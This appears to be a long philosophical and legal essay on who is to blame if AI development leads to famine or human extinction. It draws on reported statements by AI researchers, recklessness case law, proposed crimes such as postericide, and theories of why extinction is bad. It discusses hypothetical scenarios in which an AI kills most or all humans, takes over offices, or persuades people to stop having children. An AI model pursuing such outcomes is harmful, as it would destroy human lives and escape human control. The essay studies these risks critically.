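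Kamm adds that acting *because* something will happen is not always acting *in order* to make it happen. Suppose a company builds on a valley's fields only because it expects the villagers to starve before they can take the land back. The formula of Ward and colleagues implies that the company intends their deaths. Kamm would first ask whether the company would take an easy, undetectable further step to kill the villagers if they unexpectedly survived. If not, she would say it did not intend them to die. This test seems too kind to the company, but whether it intended the deaths matters less than one might think, because it knew the villagers would starve and had no good enough reason to let that happen.

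### When people know and carry on

Nobody deserves much blame for buying a robot in the first years of the story. But suppose that by 2032 every government has a reliable forecast that most people will starve within five years unless the conversion of farmland stops. If the conversion continues, saying only that nobody intended the deaths is misleading.

Many people would only be failing to act, and the law is usually lenient about omissions, though a landowner who installs more panels is acting. In England, a stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond commits no crime. But parents must save their children, and someone who has accidentally created a danger must try to deal with it, as the squatter had to when he woke on his smouldering mattress. Similarly, governments and companies that had built the automated economy in good faith would have to do what they reasonably could once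 they read the forecast, even if none of them could end the famine alone.

Oblique intent is harder to apply, because the defendant must know that his own act will kill somebody, not just that everyone will die. A landowner among thousands may be certain that there will be a famine but think it will be just as bad whatever he does, which would probably not be enough under *Woollin*. A prosecutor would have an easier case against a minister who could stop the conversion by signing an order but instead signs a law to speed it up.

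| What people know | One landowner among thousands | A minister who speeds up the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen famine | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| A careful person would have foreseen it | Negligent | Negligent, perhaps grossly |
| Famine is a serious possibility | Reckless | Reckless |
| Famine is virtually certain | Acts wrongly, but a murder conviction is doubtful | Oblique intent, and probably murder |

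By then machines might hold most of the votes and offices. We could judge them as we judge the minister if they were moral agents. If they weren't, the humans who gave them power would have entrusted billions of lives to officials who could not be blamed for anything.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought looking for culprits was often the wrong response to harms of this kind. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or official has treated her particularly badly. Young held that everyone whose actions help sustain a system that produces such harms shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and doesn't imply guilt. People can meet it only by acting together, and how much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the system, their interest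 in changing it, and how easily they can organise.

On this view, the minister and the largest landowners would have to do the most, but farm workers, engineers and customers would have duties too. An engineer could organise a refusal to maintain software that bids for farmland, and a customer could at least vote for a party that promised to protect that land. Working out these duties is much more useful in 2032 than arguing about who sold the first field. The view also suits people who can't be sure they have done anything wrong but can see that something has to change.

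Young was reluctant to blame people afterwards for failing to take up this responsibility. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that this makes little sense. If people ought to have acted and could have, they are guilty of failing to act once the time for it has passed. Nussbaum seems right, at least about those who knew of the danger and could have helped without ruining themselves. A landowner who switched to solar panels in 2029 may have done nothing wrong. But if he read the forecast in 2032 and spent the next five years lobbying against limits on solar farms, he would share the blame for the famine, even though he never wanted anyone to starve.

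## Developers who build a system they think may kill everyone

In the story of the automated economy, people had to decide what to do about a reliable forecast of famine. AI developers have no forecast that reliable, but some say publicly that the systems they are working towards could kill everyone.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had worked there for four months, and before that at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), he added that those developing the technology sincerely think it could wipe out humanity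 before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* wrongly gives his figure as under 10%. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reports that Hubinger later said the risk from present models was low.

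Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that companies carry on anyway because they are under commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors.

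These statements are easy to overinterpret. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under but did not call it fake, and Hubinger was giving a personal estimate. Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though he feared it would.

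The angriest response came from the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He took the engineers to be saying that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, probably couldn't stop it from going off by accident, and had "no interest in stopping". The last part is unfair, because in the thread that The Code reproduces, Marks wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down". The word "threatened" is also wrong, because people make threats to get something, and the engineers were giving a warning. But Newport's complaint doesn't depend on either point. It is natural to ask why someone who thinks his work may kill everyone is still doing it.

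### Eight hundred million expected deaths

If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000.

That is roughly ten times the number who died in the Second World War. Spread evenly over a decade, the risk is about 1% a year for each person. A little under 0.8% of people worldwide now die each year from all causes, so on Hubinger's estimate AI more than doubles the average person's chance of dying in the next ten years.

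A developer who takes a 10% risk with eight billion lives thinks that probably nobody will die, so he does not intend any deaths, even obliquely. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, but that is an average over possible outcomes and does not describe his state of mind. It therefore does not show that he is as guilty as someone who kills 800 million people. A factory owner who knows that his waste is certain to poison 800 million people does obliquely intend their deaths, and a court could convict him of murder.

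A developer who thinks his system may kill everyone is not guilty of attempted murder. English law requires an intent to kill for that crime, and under the Model Penal Code the defendant must at least believe that his act will cause death. If nobody has died, he has not committed murder or manslaughter. Some American states could charge him with reckless endangerment, but the Code treats that as a misdemeanour, about as serious as pointing a loaded gun at one person. England has no general crime of endangering life.

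Hubinger's figure is also for AI as a whole. If one company's closing would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%, the company adds eight million expected deaths by staying open. If its closing would raise the risk, it adds none by staying open.

### Would it be reckless?

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company agrees with Hubinger's estimate and is about to approve training what he expects to be the first superintelligence. To show that he is reckless, we have to show that he is aware of a risk, that the risk is substantial, and that he has no good enough reason to take it.

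He is clearly aware of the risk, since he has put a number on it. Others in the industry may be less aware of it. Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If they knew the stakes, failing to internalize them would not excuse them. A driver who texts knows it is dangerous even if he has never pictured himself hitting a child. But an engineer who has never thought about extinction is negligent at most.

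The executive also wouldn't be consciously taking a risk if he didn't believe his own figure, though he would be lying. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about doom to impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger made his statement. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* says that such warnings excite investors. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* asks whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from pretending, because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still has a stake in OpenAI.

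A 10% chance of killing everyone is substantial by ordinary standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Even a much smaller risk might be too large. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. With today's population, that risk would amount to about 24,000 expected deaths.

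But there has to be a real risk, since nobody can disregard a danger that does not exist. Newport doubts that one does, at least of extinction. The systems behind this summer's break-ins were programs that repeatedly asked a language model what to do next and then did it, and he thinks such programs can't become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, the executive is like a man who pulls the trigger of a gun without knowing that it is empty. So one of the developers' harshest critics has offered them a better legal defence than they have offered themselves. (He does think they are reckless about lesser harms, and compares their work to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square.)

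It also matters when the executive takes the risk. If Hubinger is right that present models are fairly safe, an executive who sells one is not yet gambling with everyone's life, but will be with a later, more capable system. But if each model helps to build the next, and nobody can tell which step is the dangerous one, a company might take the risk without knowing it at the time.

The hardest question is whether the executive can justify the risk. A surgeon can justify an operation that will probably kill a patient who would certainly die without it. Whether the executive is reckless depends mostly on whether any of his reasons are as good as the surgeon's.

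### Russian roulette

In 1945 a Pennsylvania teenager, James Malone, put one cartridge into a revolver with five chambers and suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his friend William Long, who was 13. Long said, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone held the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had not expected it to go off, given where he had put the cartridge.

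In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder, although he had not wanted to hurt the friend he killed. The judges put the chance of the gun firing at 60%, because he had tried three of its five chambers. They held that a person shows malice by doing an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others". The Model Penal Code's rule on extreme indifference now covers cases of this kind.

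Like Malone, the executive has nothing against the people he endangers, knows that he could kill them, and hopes that a precaution he has little reason to trust will prevent it. He may also take comfort that his earlier models killed nobody. Malone's first two pulls of the trigger killed nobody either, but they raised the chance that the next would fire the bullet from one in five to one in three. If each new model is more capable than the last, the earlier models' safety record may be no more reassuring than Malone's first two pulls.

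The analogy fails in other respects. The executive is less likely to kill than Malone was, although courts have set no minimum probability for murder, and Malone would probably have been convicted even if he had pulled the trigger only once. Malone also acted alone and only for amusement, whereas the executive needs thousands of people to help him and may have a serious purpose. Some developers spend their working lives trying to prevent the deaths, which we would hardly expect from someone who didn't care about them. Developers are also risking their own lives and their families', but this counts for less, just as having his own children in the car gives a drunk driver no more right to endanger other people.

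Whether the executive is extremely indifferent seems to depend on what he would give up to make people safer. Suppose his safety staff tell him that a six-month delay would halve the risk, and he refuses because a rival would launch first and take his customers. His case is then quite close to Malone's. If he accepts the delay, publishes what his staff have found and asks the government to regulate him, he may still be reckless, but it would be odd to call him a murderer. In England, as we saw, even the executive who refuses the delay would be guilty of manslaughter at most.

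### If I don't, somebody else will

Developers most often defend themselves by saying that their rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. Stopping would save nobody if it only handed the lead to a less careful company.

The claim that a rival would build the system anyway is a weak excuse by itself. A hired killer is not excused because his client could have hired someone else. The excuse is also circular when several companies use it, because each relies on bad behaviour that the others say they would give up. If three companies would each stop provided that the other two did, they have good reason to accept a binding agreement. A company that refuses such an agreement, or lobbies against it, can no longer say that its rivals leave it no choice.

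Some people in the industry pass this test better than others. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours binding rules that would slow every company down. According to Zeteo, Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Zeteo unfairly treats this as permission to kill up to 50, but a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make the deaths below it legal. Still, a company that thinks the government should stop others from taking such a risk can't easily justify risking everyone's lives itself.

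Fear of rivals can also be exaggerated. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify continuing.

### The careful builder

A better version of the defence is that a careful company makes everyone safer, as well as taking a rival's place. Marks says he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will lower the chance of extinction. If it does, it would be strange to accuse him of gambling with people's lives.

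Whether a whole company can say the same depends on how its rivals respond. The figures here are invented.

| What the careful company does | Risk that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 12% | 960 million |
| Joins, and its rivals carry on as before | 10% | 800 million |
| Joins, and its rivals speed up | 13% | 1,040 million |

In the second row, the company reduces expected deaths by 160 million by joining. In the third, it increases them by 80 million, however careful it is, because its joining makes everyone else hurry. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, and a company that may soon be worth $2 trillion has too much money at stake to be the best judge.

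The Model Penal Code allows a person to break the law to avoid a greater evil. But someone charged with a crime of recklessness cannot use this defence if he recklessly helped create the situation that forced him to choose. A firm that joined the AI race late, and only to make it safer, could perhaps use the defence, but a firm that knowingly helped start the race could not.

A developer can also be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Marks writes that developers have methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing that reliably aligns them. Insofar as they have a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can train today's systems. If someone is certain to build a dangerous system, the people at risk should prefer that the most careful developer does it, but they would still want that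 developer to try first to stop anyone from building it.

### Vast benefits and uncertain odds

About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could cure enough diseases to prevent half of those deaths, every year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and a developer might say that the people who want to wait are the ones gambling. This is a serious argument, and the closest to the surgeon's.

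But it is an argument for building superintelligence eventually, not for building it now. On a simple count of lives, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than

30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

If the risk is 10% and nobody yet has a plan for alignment, a year of safety research could plausibly achieve that, though it might not if everyone else used the year to catch up. The benefits also may not require superintelligence. Newport argues that most of what people want from AI doesn't depend on agents that work unsupervised for days with hacking tools. He may underestimate what businesses would pay for such agents, but designing drugs doesn't require breaking into other people's computers.

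A developer might also say that the 10% is only a guess. The Next Web notes that such estimates are not measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, because there have been no earlier superintelligences.

This helps only a developer who has good grounds for thinking that the true figure is tiny, not one who simply doesn't know. A man who has no idea whether anyone is inside a dark house should not fire a rifle into it, precisely because he doesn't know. Hubinger's guess is not eccentric. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has suggested 10% to 20%. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control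 of advanced AI. These estimates could all be wrong, but that possibility doesn't excuse an executive who agrees with them.

### Nobody asked the people at risk

Long, the 13-year-old victim, told Malone to go ahead. This did not help Malone, because a victim's consent is no defence to murder, and a boy of that age could hardly have given it. The people whom AI might kill have not agreed even in that limited sense. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not accepted a one-in-ten chance of dying, and neither has someone who has never used one.

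We impose risks on one another without asking, for instance by driving. Most people accept this because the risk from each trip is small, nearly everyone gains from roads, and voters can change the speed limit. A developer could claim that nearly everyone would gain from superintelligence too, but the gains and losses would fall unevenly. An eighty-year-old woman with cancer might be glad to take a 10% risk of death for a good chance of a cure, while her healthy six-year-old grandson has much more to lose.

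It is reasonable to ask that the decision be made by people who answer to those at risk. Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, because one person could then veto any project that put others at the slightest risk, such as a dam. Coxon, quoted by CTech, calls the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". A parliament would have a better claim to decide than a company, though the American Congress has no authority to gamble with the lives of Kenyans. Even if 60% of the world voted in favour, it isn't obvious that they would be entitled to risk the lives of the other 40%.

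Public consent would therefore not make every gamble permissible, but the lack of it weakens the developer's other defences. The surgeon's operation is justified partly because the patient, or someone who speaks for him, has agreed to it.

### If nobody dies

Suppose two executives in different possible worlds run the same kind of company and have the same evidence. Each approves a superintelligence that he or she thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In one world everybody dies, while in the other the AI cures malaria and the executive gets a medal.

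Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this problem "moral luck" in 1976. Nagel's example was a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the pavement. We blame him far more if he kills someone walking there than if the pavement is empty. Yet it seems unfair to blame people for things they could not control, and he did not control who was on the pavement. Legal judgments also depend on the outcome. Malone could not have been a murderer if he had put the gun away after two clicks, even though he would have treated his friend's life in nearly the same way.

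The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggested that luck affects what people are to blame for, but not how much they are to blame. This seems right about the two executives. One is to blame for eight billion deaths and the other for none, but they made the same decision for the same reasons, so we should think equally badly of both.

A further reason not to wait for the outcome is that if the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold a trial. Any developer judged for gambling with everyone's life will therefore be judged in a world where humanity survived. If we blamed people only for bad results, we could never blame anyone for taking this risk. Survival would not show that the critics were wrong, either. We would have a 90% chance of surviving if the risk was 10%, and a 99% chance if it was 1%, so surviving would hardly help us tell which risk we had taken.

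### Employees and investors

The executive could not build a superintelligence without engineers and money for chips. A company may be to blame as a group agent, but that doesn't settle how far its staff and shareholders share the blame.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person can be an accomplice to a crime of recklessness if he means to help with the dangerous conduct and is himself reckless about the deaths. So if the executive killed some people but not everyone, an engineer who helped train the model and shared the executive's view of the risk could also be guilty. An engineer who reasonably believed the model was safe would not be guilty, and neither would the company's cook, who did not mean to help train it.

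A developer's moral responsibility seems to depend on how much he knows, how much his work adds to the danger, and how easily he could leave. If Marks is right that senior people are more worried, those with the most power to change course also have the least excuse. Most AI researchers could find another job without much hardship, so few are in the position of the landowner who would lose his home. A good researcher is hard to replace within a week, though he may say otherwise to justify staying. When many leave together, or say publicly why they are leaving, the company may have to change. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

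Coxon spent three years helping to train such models, and resigning did not undo that. Hubinger and Marks have stayed, which is worse than resigning if they lend a reckless company a good reputation, but better if they make its models safer. Someone in their position could ask whether the company would be more dangerous without them or only slower. They have also told the public what they believe. A warning is little use to people who cannot escape the danger, but it gives governments a chance to act, and Malone's kind of gambler usually gives no warning.

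Investors are less directly involved, but they may soon be unable to say they didn't know the risks. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose their risks to investors before they go public, perhaps including existential ones. Someone who buys newly issued shares after reading that the product could kill everyone is knowingly helping to pay for its development. Someone with a few hundred dollars in a pension fund that tracks the whole market bears negligible blame. A fund that owns 5% of the company and votes against a safety committee because it would delay the next model is much more to blame.

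### Postericide

The law barely applies to any of these people until somebody dies. In *Endangering humanity*, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes to change that with a new international crime, "postericide". A person would commit it by intentional or reckless systematic conduct "fit to bring about near human extinction". A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had died or that the defendant wanted anyone to die.

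McKinnon argues that people can now endanger present and future life on a scale that was once impossible, and that the moral ideas behind international criminal law require it to cover such dangers. Her proposal would fill a gap, because genocide requires an aim that the executive doesn't have, and extermination requires an attack on civilians, which a training run is not. It also makes sense to define the crime by the danger, because if someone did cause extinction, nobody would be left to prosecute them.

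*Endangering humanity* is not specifically about AI, but the executive seems to fit the definition. He is running a years-long programme that he thinks could kill everyone, and the only remaining question is whether he has a good enough reason.

The hardest problem is the word "fit". People should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime, but AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost nothing to more than one in ten. A court would have to choose between them. It could instead judge the executive by his own estimate, but then an executive who said 10% would be at greater legal risk than one who deliberately avoided making an estimate, and companies would soon stop estimating. It would be better to judge him by what a careful person with the same evidence would have thought.

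Other critics might object to including recklessness, since international crimes mostly require intent or knowledge. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes an alternative crime, omnicide, limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. It would cover a cult that released a plague to kill everyone, and perhaps a developer who wanted AI to replace us, but not anyone who only risked causing extinction. If the purpose is to prevent extinction, this seems to exclude the people the law is more likely to deter. The threat of prison might deter a chief executive with lawyers and a family, but it won't deter someone who wants to kill everyone, including himself.

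In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, McKinnon also describes certain agents as "vicariously liable" for corporations that impose these risks. This could be unfair to a director who voted against the project and tried to stop it. It would be fairer to limit liability to those who could have prevented the conduct and didn't, as the rule on command responsibility does.

It is also unclear who would enforce the law. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI companies are based, has joined the International Criminal Court. If only the more law-abiding countries made postericide a crime, they might drive out careful developers and leave the less careful ones. McKinnon concedes that international criminal law "notoriously lacks teeth", and says that making postericide a real offence may not be "the real prize". She thinks the law's main value is in expressing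 shared ideals. Most people who plan genocides never stand trial, but the word "genocide" has still changed how people think about what they do. The word "postericide" might also change how people think about the actions of executives who now say they are taking a calculated risk.

A national law could be more precise. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A prosecutor would only have to prove that the system had abilities the bill forbids, not how likely extinction was. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities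 across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. That is not a strong objection by itself, because drunk driving laws also punish people for harm they could cause. Reason's criticism of the drafting is more persuasive. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate AI research, which the bill's sponsors say today's models already have. The bill could therefore criminalize people whose products, in Hubinger's view, carry little risk of killing anyone.

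The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass. Several current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If it passed, American developers could no longer say that another American company would build superintelligence anyway, but they could still say that China would. This is presumably why the bill also calls for international agreements.

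## Killing most people, killing everyone, and leaving AI successors

If developers gamble with everyone's lives and lose, there is more than one way for it to end. Suppose eight billion people are alive, and an AI brings about one of three outcomes:

1. Survivors. It kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million.
2. Nobody. It kills everyone and goes on looking for prime numbers, without feeling anything.
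3. Successors. It kills everyone, and afterwards billions of AI systems live on Earth, make friends, write music and enjoy their lives.

Almost everyone would say that it is worse for AI to kill all humans than to leave some survivors, but philosophers disagree about whether it is slightly or vastly worse. They also disagree about whether leaving happy machines as successors would make up for any of the deaths.

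### The last 1%

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because most of human history could still lie ahead if anyone survives. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more.

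The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views on human extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process is bad if people suffer or die early. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody exists afterwards, because the world loses the happiness of future generations, or art and science, or perhaps the only beings that can tell right from wrong. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without people, although most condemn killing people to bring that about.

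Torres illustrates the disagreement with two worlds, one of 11 billion people and one of 10 billion. A catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each, so humanity ends only in the second. The two catastrophes are equally bad on an equivalence view, but the second is far worse on a further-loss view.

We can put rough numbers on Parfit's comparison. Count each death as one unit of loss. Suppose that if humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live good lives, and that a further-loss view counts each of those missing lives as one unit too. The share of the total loss that comes from killing the last 80 million people is then

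(0.08 billion + 100 billion) ÷ (8 billion + 100 billion) ≈ 93%.

On an equivalence view, it is 0.08 ÷ 8, or 1%, but other assumptions give different answers. The last row uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

| What counts | Loss from the first 99% of deaths | Loss from the last 1% | Share from the last 1% |
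|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 7.92 billion | 0.08 billion | 1% |
| 100 billion future lives, each counted as a hundredth of a death | 7.92 billion | 1.08 billion | 12% |
| 100 billion future lives, counted fully | 7.92 billion | 100.08 billion | 93% |
| 500 trillion future lives, counted fully | 7.92 billion | about 500 trillion | 99.998% |

These figures assume the survivors recover completely. That may be reasonable after Parfit's nuclear war, which is over once the bombs have fallen, but an AI that has killed 99% of humanity is still there. If the survivors have only an even chance of rebuilding, the first 7.92 billion deaths already eliminate half of humanity's expected future, and the 93% in the third row falls to about 46%. If the AI keeps the survivors on a reserve they can never leave, most of the future may be gone before the last people die. So with AI, the gap between Survivors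 and Nobody could be much smaller than in Parfit's example.

The bottom row shows what is attractive and what is hard to believe about further-loss views. In 2013 the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer wrote with Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths. But if the arithmetic is right, killing 7.92 billion people accounts for less than 0.002% of the loss, and it is hard to accept that their deaths matter so little by comparison.

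Defenders of equivalence views can object more simply that nobody would be around to suffer from humanity's absence. This objection seems inadequate, because the quality of lives that have not begun can matter. If a couple knew that any child of theirs would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to have one. It doesn't follow, however, that we have equally strong reasons to create happy people.

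A person can also think extinction uniquely bad without adding up trillions of future lives. Samuel Scheffler points out that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that songs, jokes and friendships would disappear with us. That gives us a reason to care about the last 80 million people in addition to the value of their own lives, without implying that the other deaths are negligible.

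Even on an equivalence view, an extinction can be worse than its death toll implies. People who know that humanity is ending may suffer a kind of despair that survivors of other disasters do not. But this depends on how the AI kills them, because people who die overnight from a virus they had never heard of have no time to despair.

### Dying out without being killed

Suppose an AI never hurts anyone but persuades everyone to stop having children, and the last person dies peacefully in 120 years. Torres uses a case like this to show how the three views differ. Equivalence theorists would have no objection if the AI used honest arguments and people chose freely. Further-loss theorists think humanity would lose the same future as it would have lost to a plague. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists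 would welcome the outcome.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached something close to the equivalence view in 2017 by applying contractualism, Scanlon's theory of right and wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, so the missing generations can't make extinction wrong. Extinction is wrong when it harms people who are alive, for example if they die early or in pain, are sterilised against their will, or spend their last years in despair.

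On this view, the AI in Nobody wrongs 80 million more people than the AI in Survivors, and wrongs each of them in much the same way as its other victims. It doesn't commit an additional wrong against anybody by ending human history. Some might object that the peaceful extinction would still be a terrible waste, and Finneron-Burns could agree that it was sad while denying that anyone had done wrong. Contractualism seems most convincing as an account of what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other things to be worth preserving.

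In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that it would be better if humanity died out, because coming into existence is always a harm. He says the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who is never born therefore avoids life's pains and loses nothing by missing its pleasures.

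But Benatar distinguishes dying out from being killed, so his view would not justify an AI in releasing a virus to end humanity. People who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live, and killing them thwarts that interest. He even allows that people might be justified in having a few more children so that the population shrinks in stages, because the last generation could suffer horribly with nobody younger to grow its food or nurse it.

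Without his distinction, pro-extinctionism would be frightening. A pro-extinctionist would in effect count the future lives in the table as negative. If he cared only about the total, he would have to call killing the last 80 million people an improvement and, with enough future lives, approve of killing all eight billion. A fringe environmental group, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for killing everyone, but Torres finds almost no other pro-extinctionists who do. The rest do not because they also think people have a right not to be killed.

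### What most people think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

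They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would be more plausible. This also favored Parfit's view, because the second catastrophe kills an extra 20% of people rather than 1%. Even so, only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants saw different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, participants read that unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

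| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a wonderful future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

The British study had 1,251 participants, and its American replication had 855. All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. In a smaller study of Oxford students, the figures were 37% for the basic version and 77% for the version with a wonderful future. Among 71 people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, they were 86% and 95%.

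Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually concentrate on the victims and forget about the future. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder. That is possible, but reminding participants about the long term was a strong hint towards his view. If the researchers had reminded them about the victims' families instead, fewer might have agreed with him. Even after the hint, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit. The version of the question with a wonderful future shows what people think if they are certain that things will turn out well, but nobody is certain of that in reality.

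Later work supports the finding that most people think human extinction would be bad, but it did not retest the comparison between 80% and 100% of people dying. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, and between 6% and 10% said it would be good. In 2019, 78% had called extinction bad. Caviola worked on both papers, so the newer one is not a fully independent check.

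A newer result complicates the earlier explanation. When Coleman and colleagues showed people a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, the highest-rated reasons included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. So people do seem to care about what comes after, but they may think that nothing outweighs the deaths of most of the people alive. Surveys can't settle whether they are right, but only a minority believe that the last 1% matters more than the other 99%.

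### Would the successors be human?

Torres notes that people who agree we should prevent human extinction may mean different things by "human". In a 2021 paper on the importance of the far future, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants of ours whose moral status is at least comparable, "even if they are non-biological". If the machines in the third outcome count as our descendants and matter as much as we do, then an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Torres says this would be "more like genocide than omnicide", because one kind of human would have destroyed another.

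This description is helpful as long as it refers only to the outcome, in which one group is gone and others have survived. It doesn't show that the killer had special intent, and as we saw, the law doesn't protect humanity as a group anyway. The killing would still be an "omnicide" as Critch and Tsimerman use the word, because their definition is about the human beings we know.

There is a sensible reason for the wide definition. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines that our distant descendants evolve into a new species that can still read our books and speak some of our languages. It would be strange to mourn this change as human extinction. But it is hard to define "us" in a way that includes these descendants and excludes an AI that has just killed everybody.

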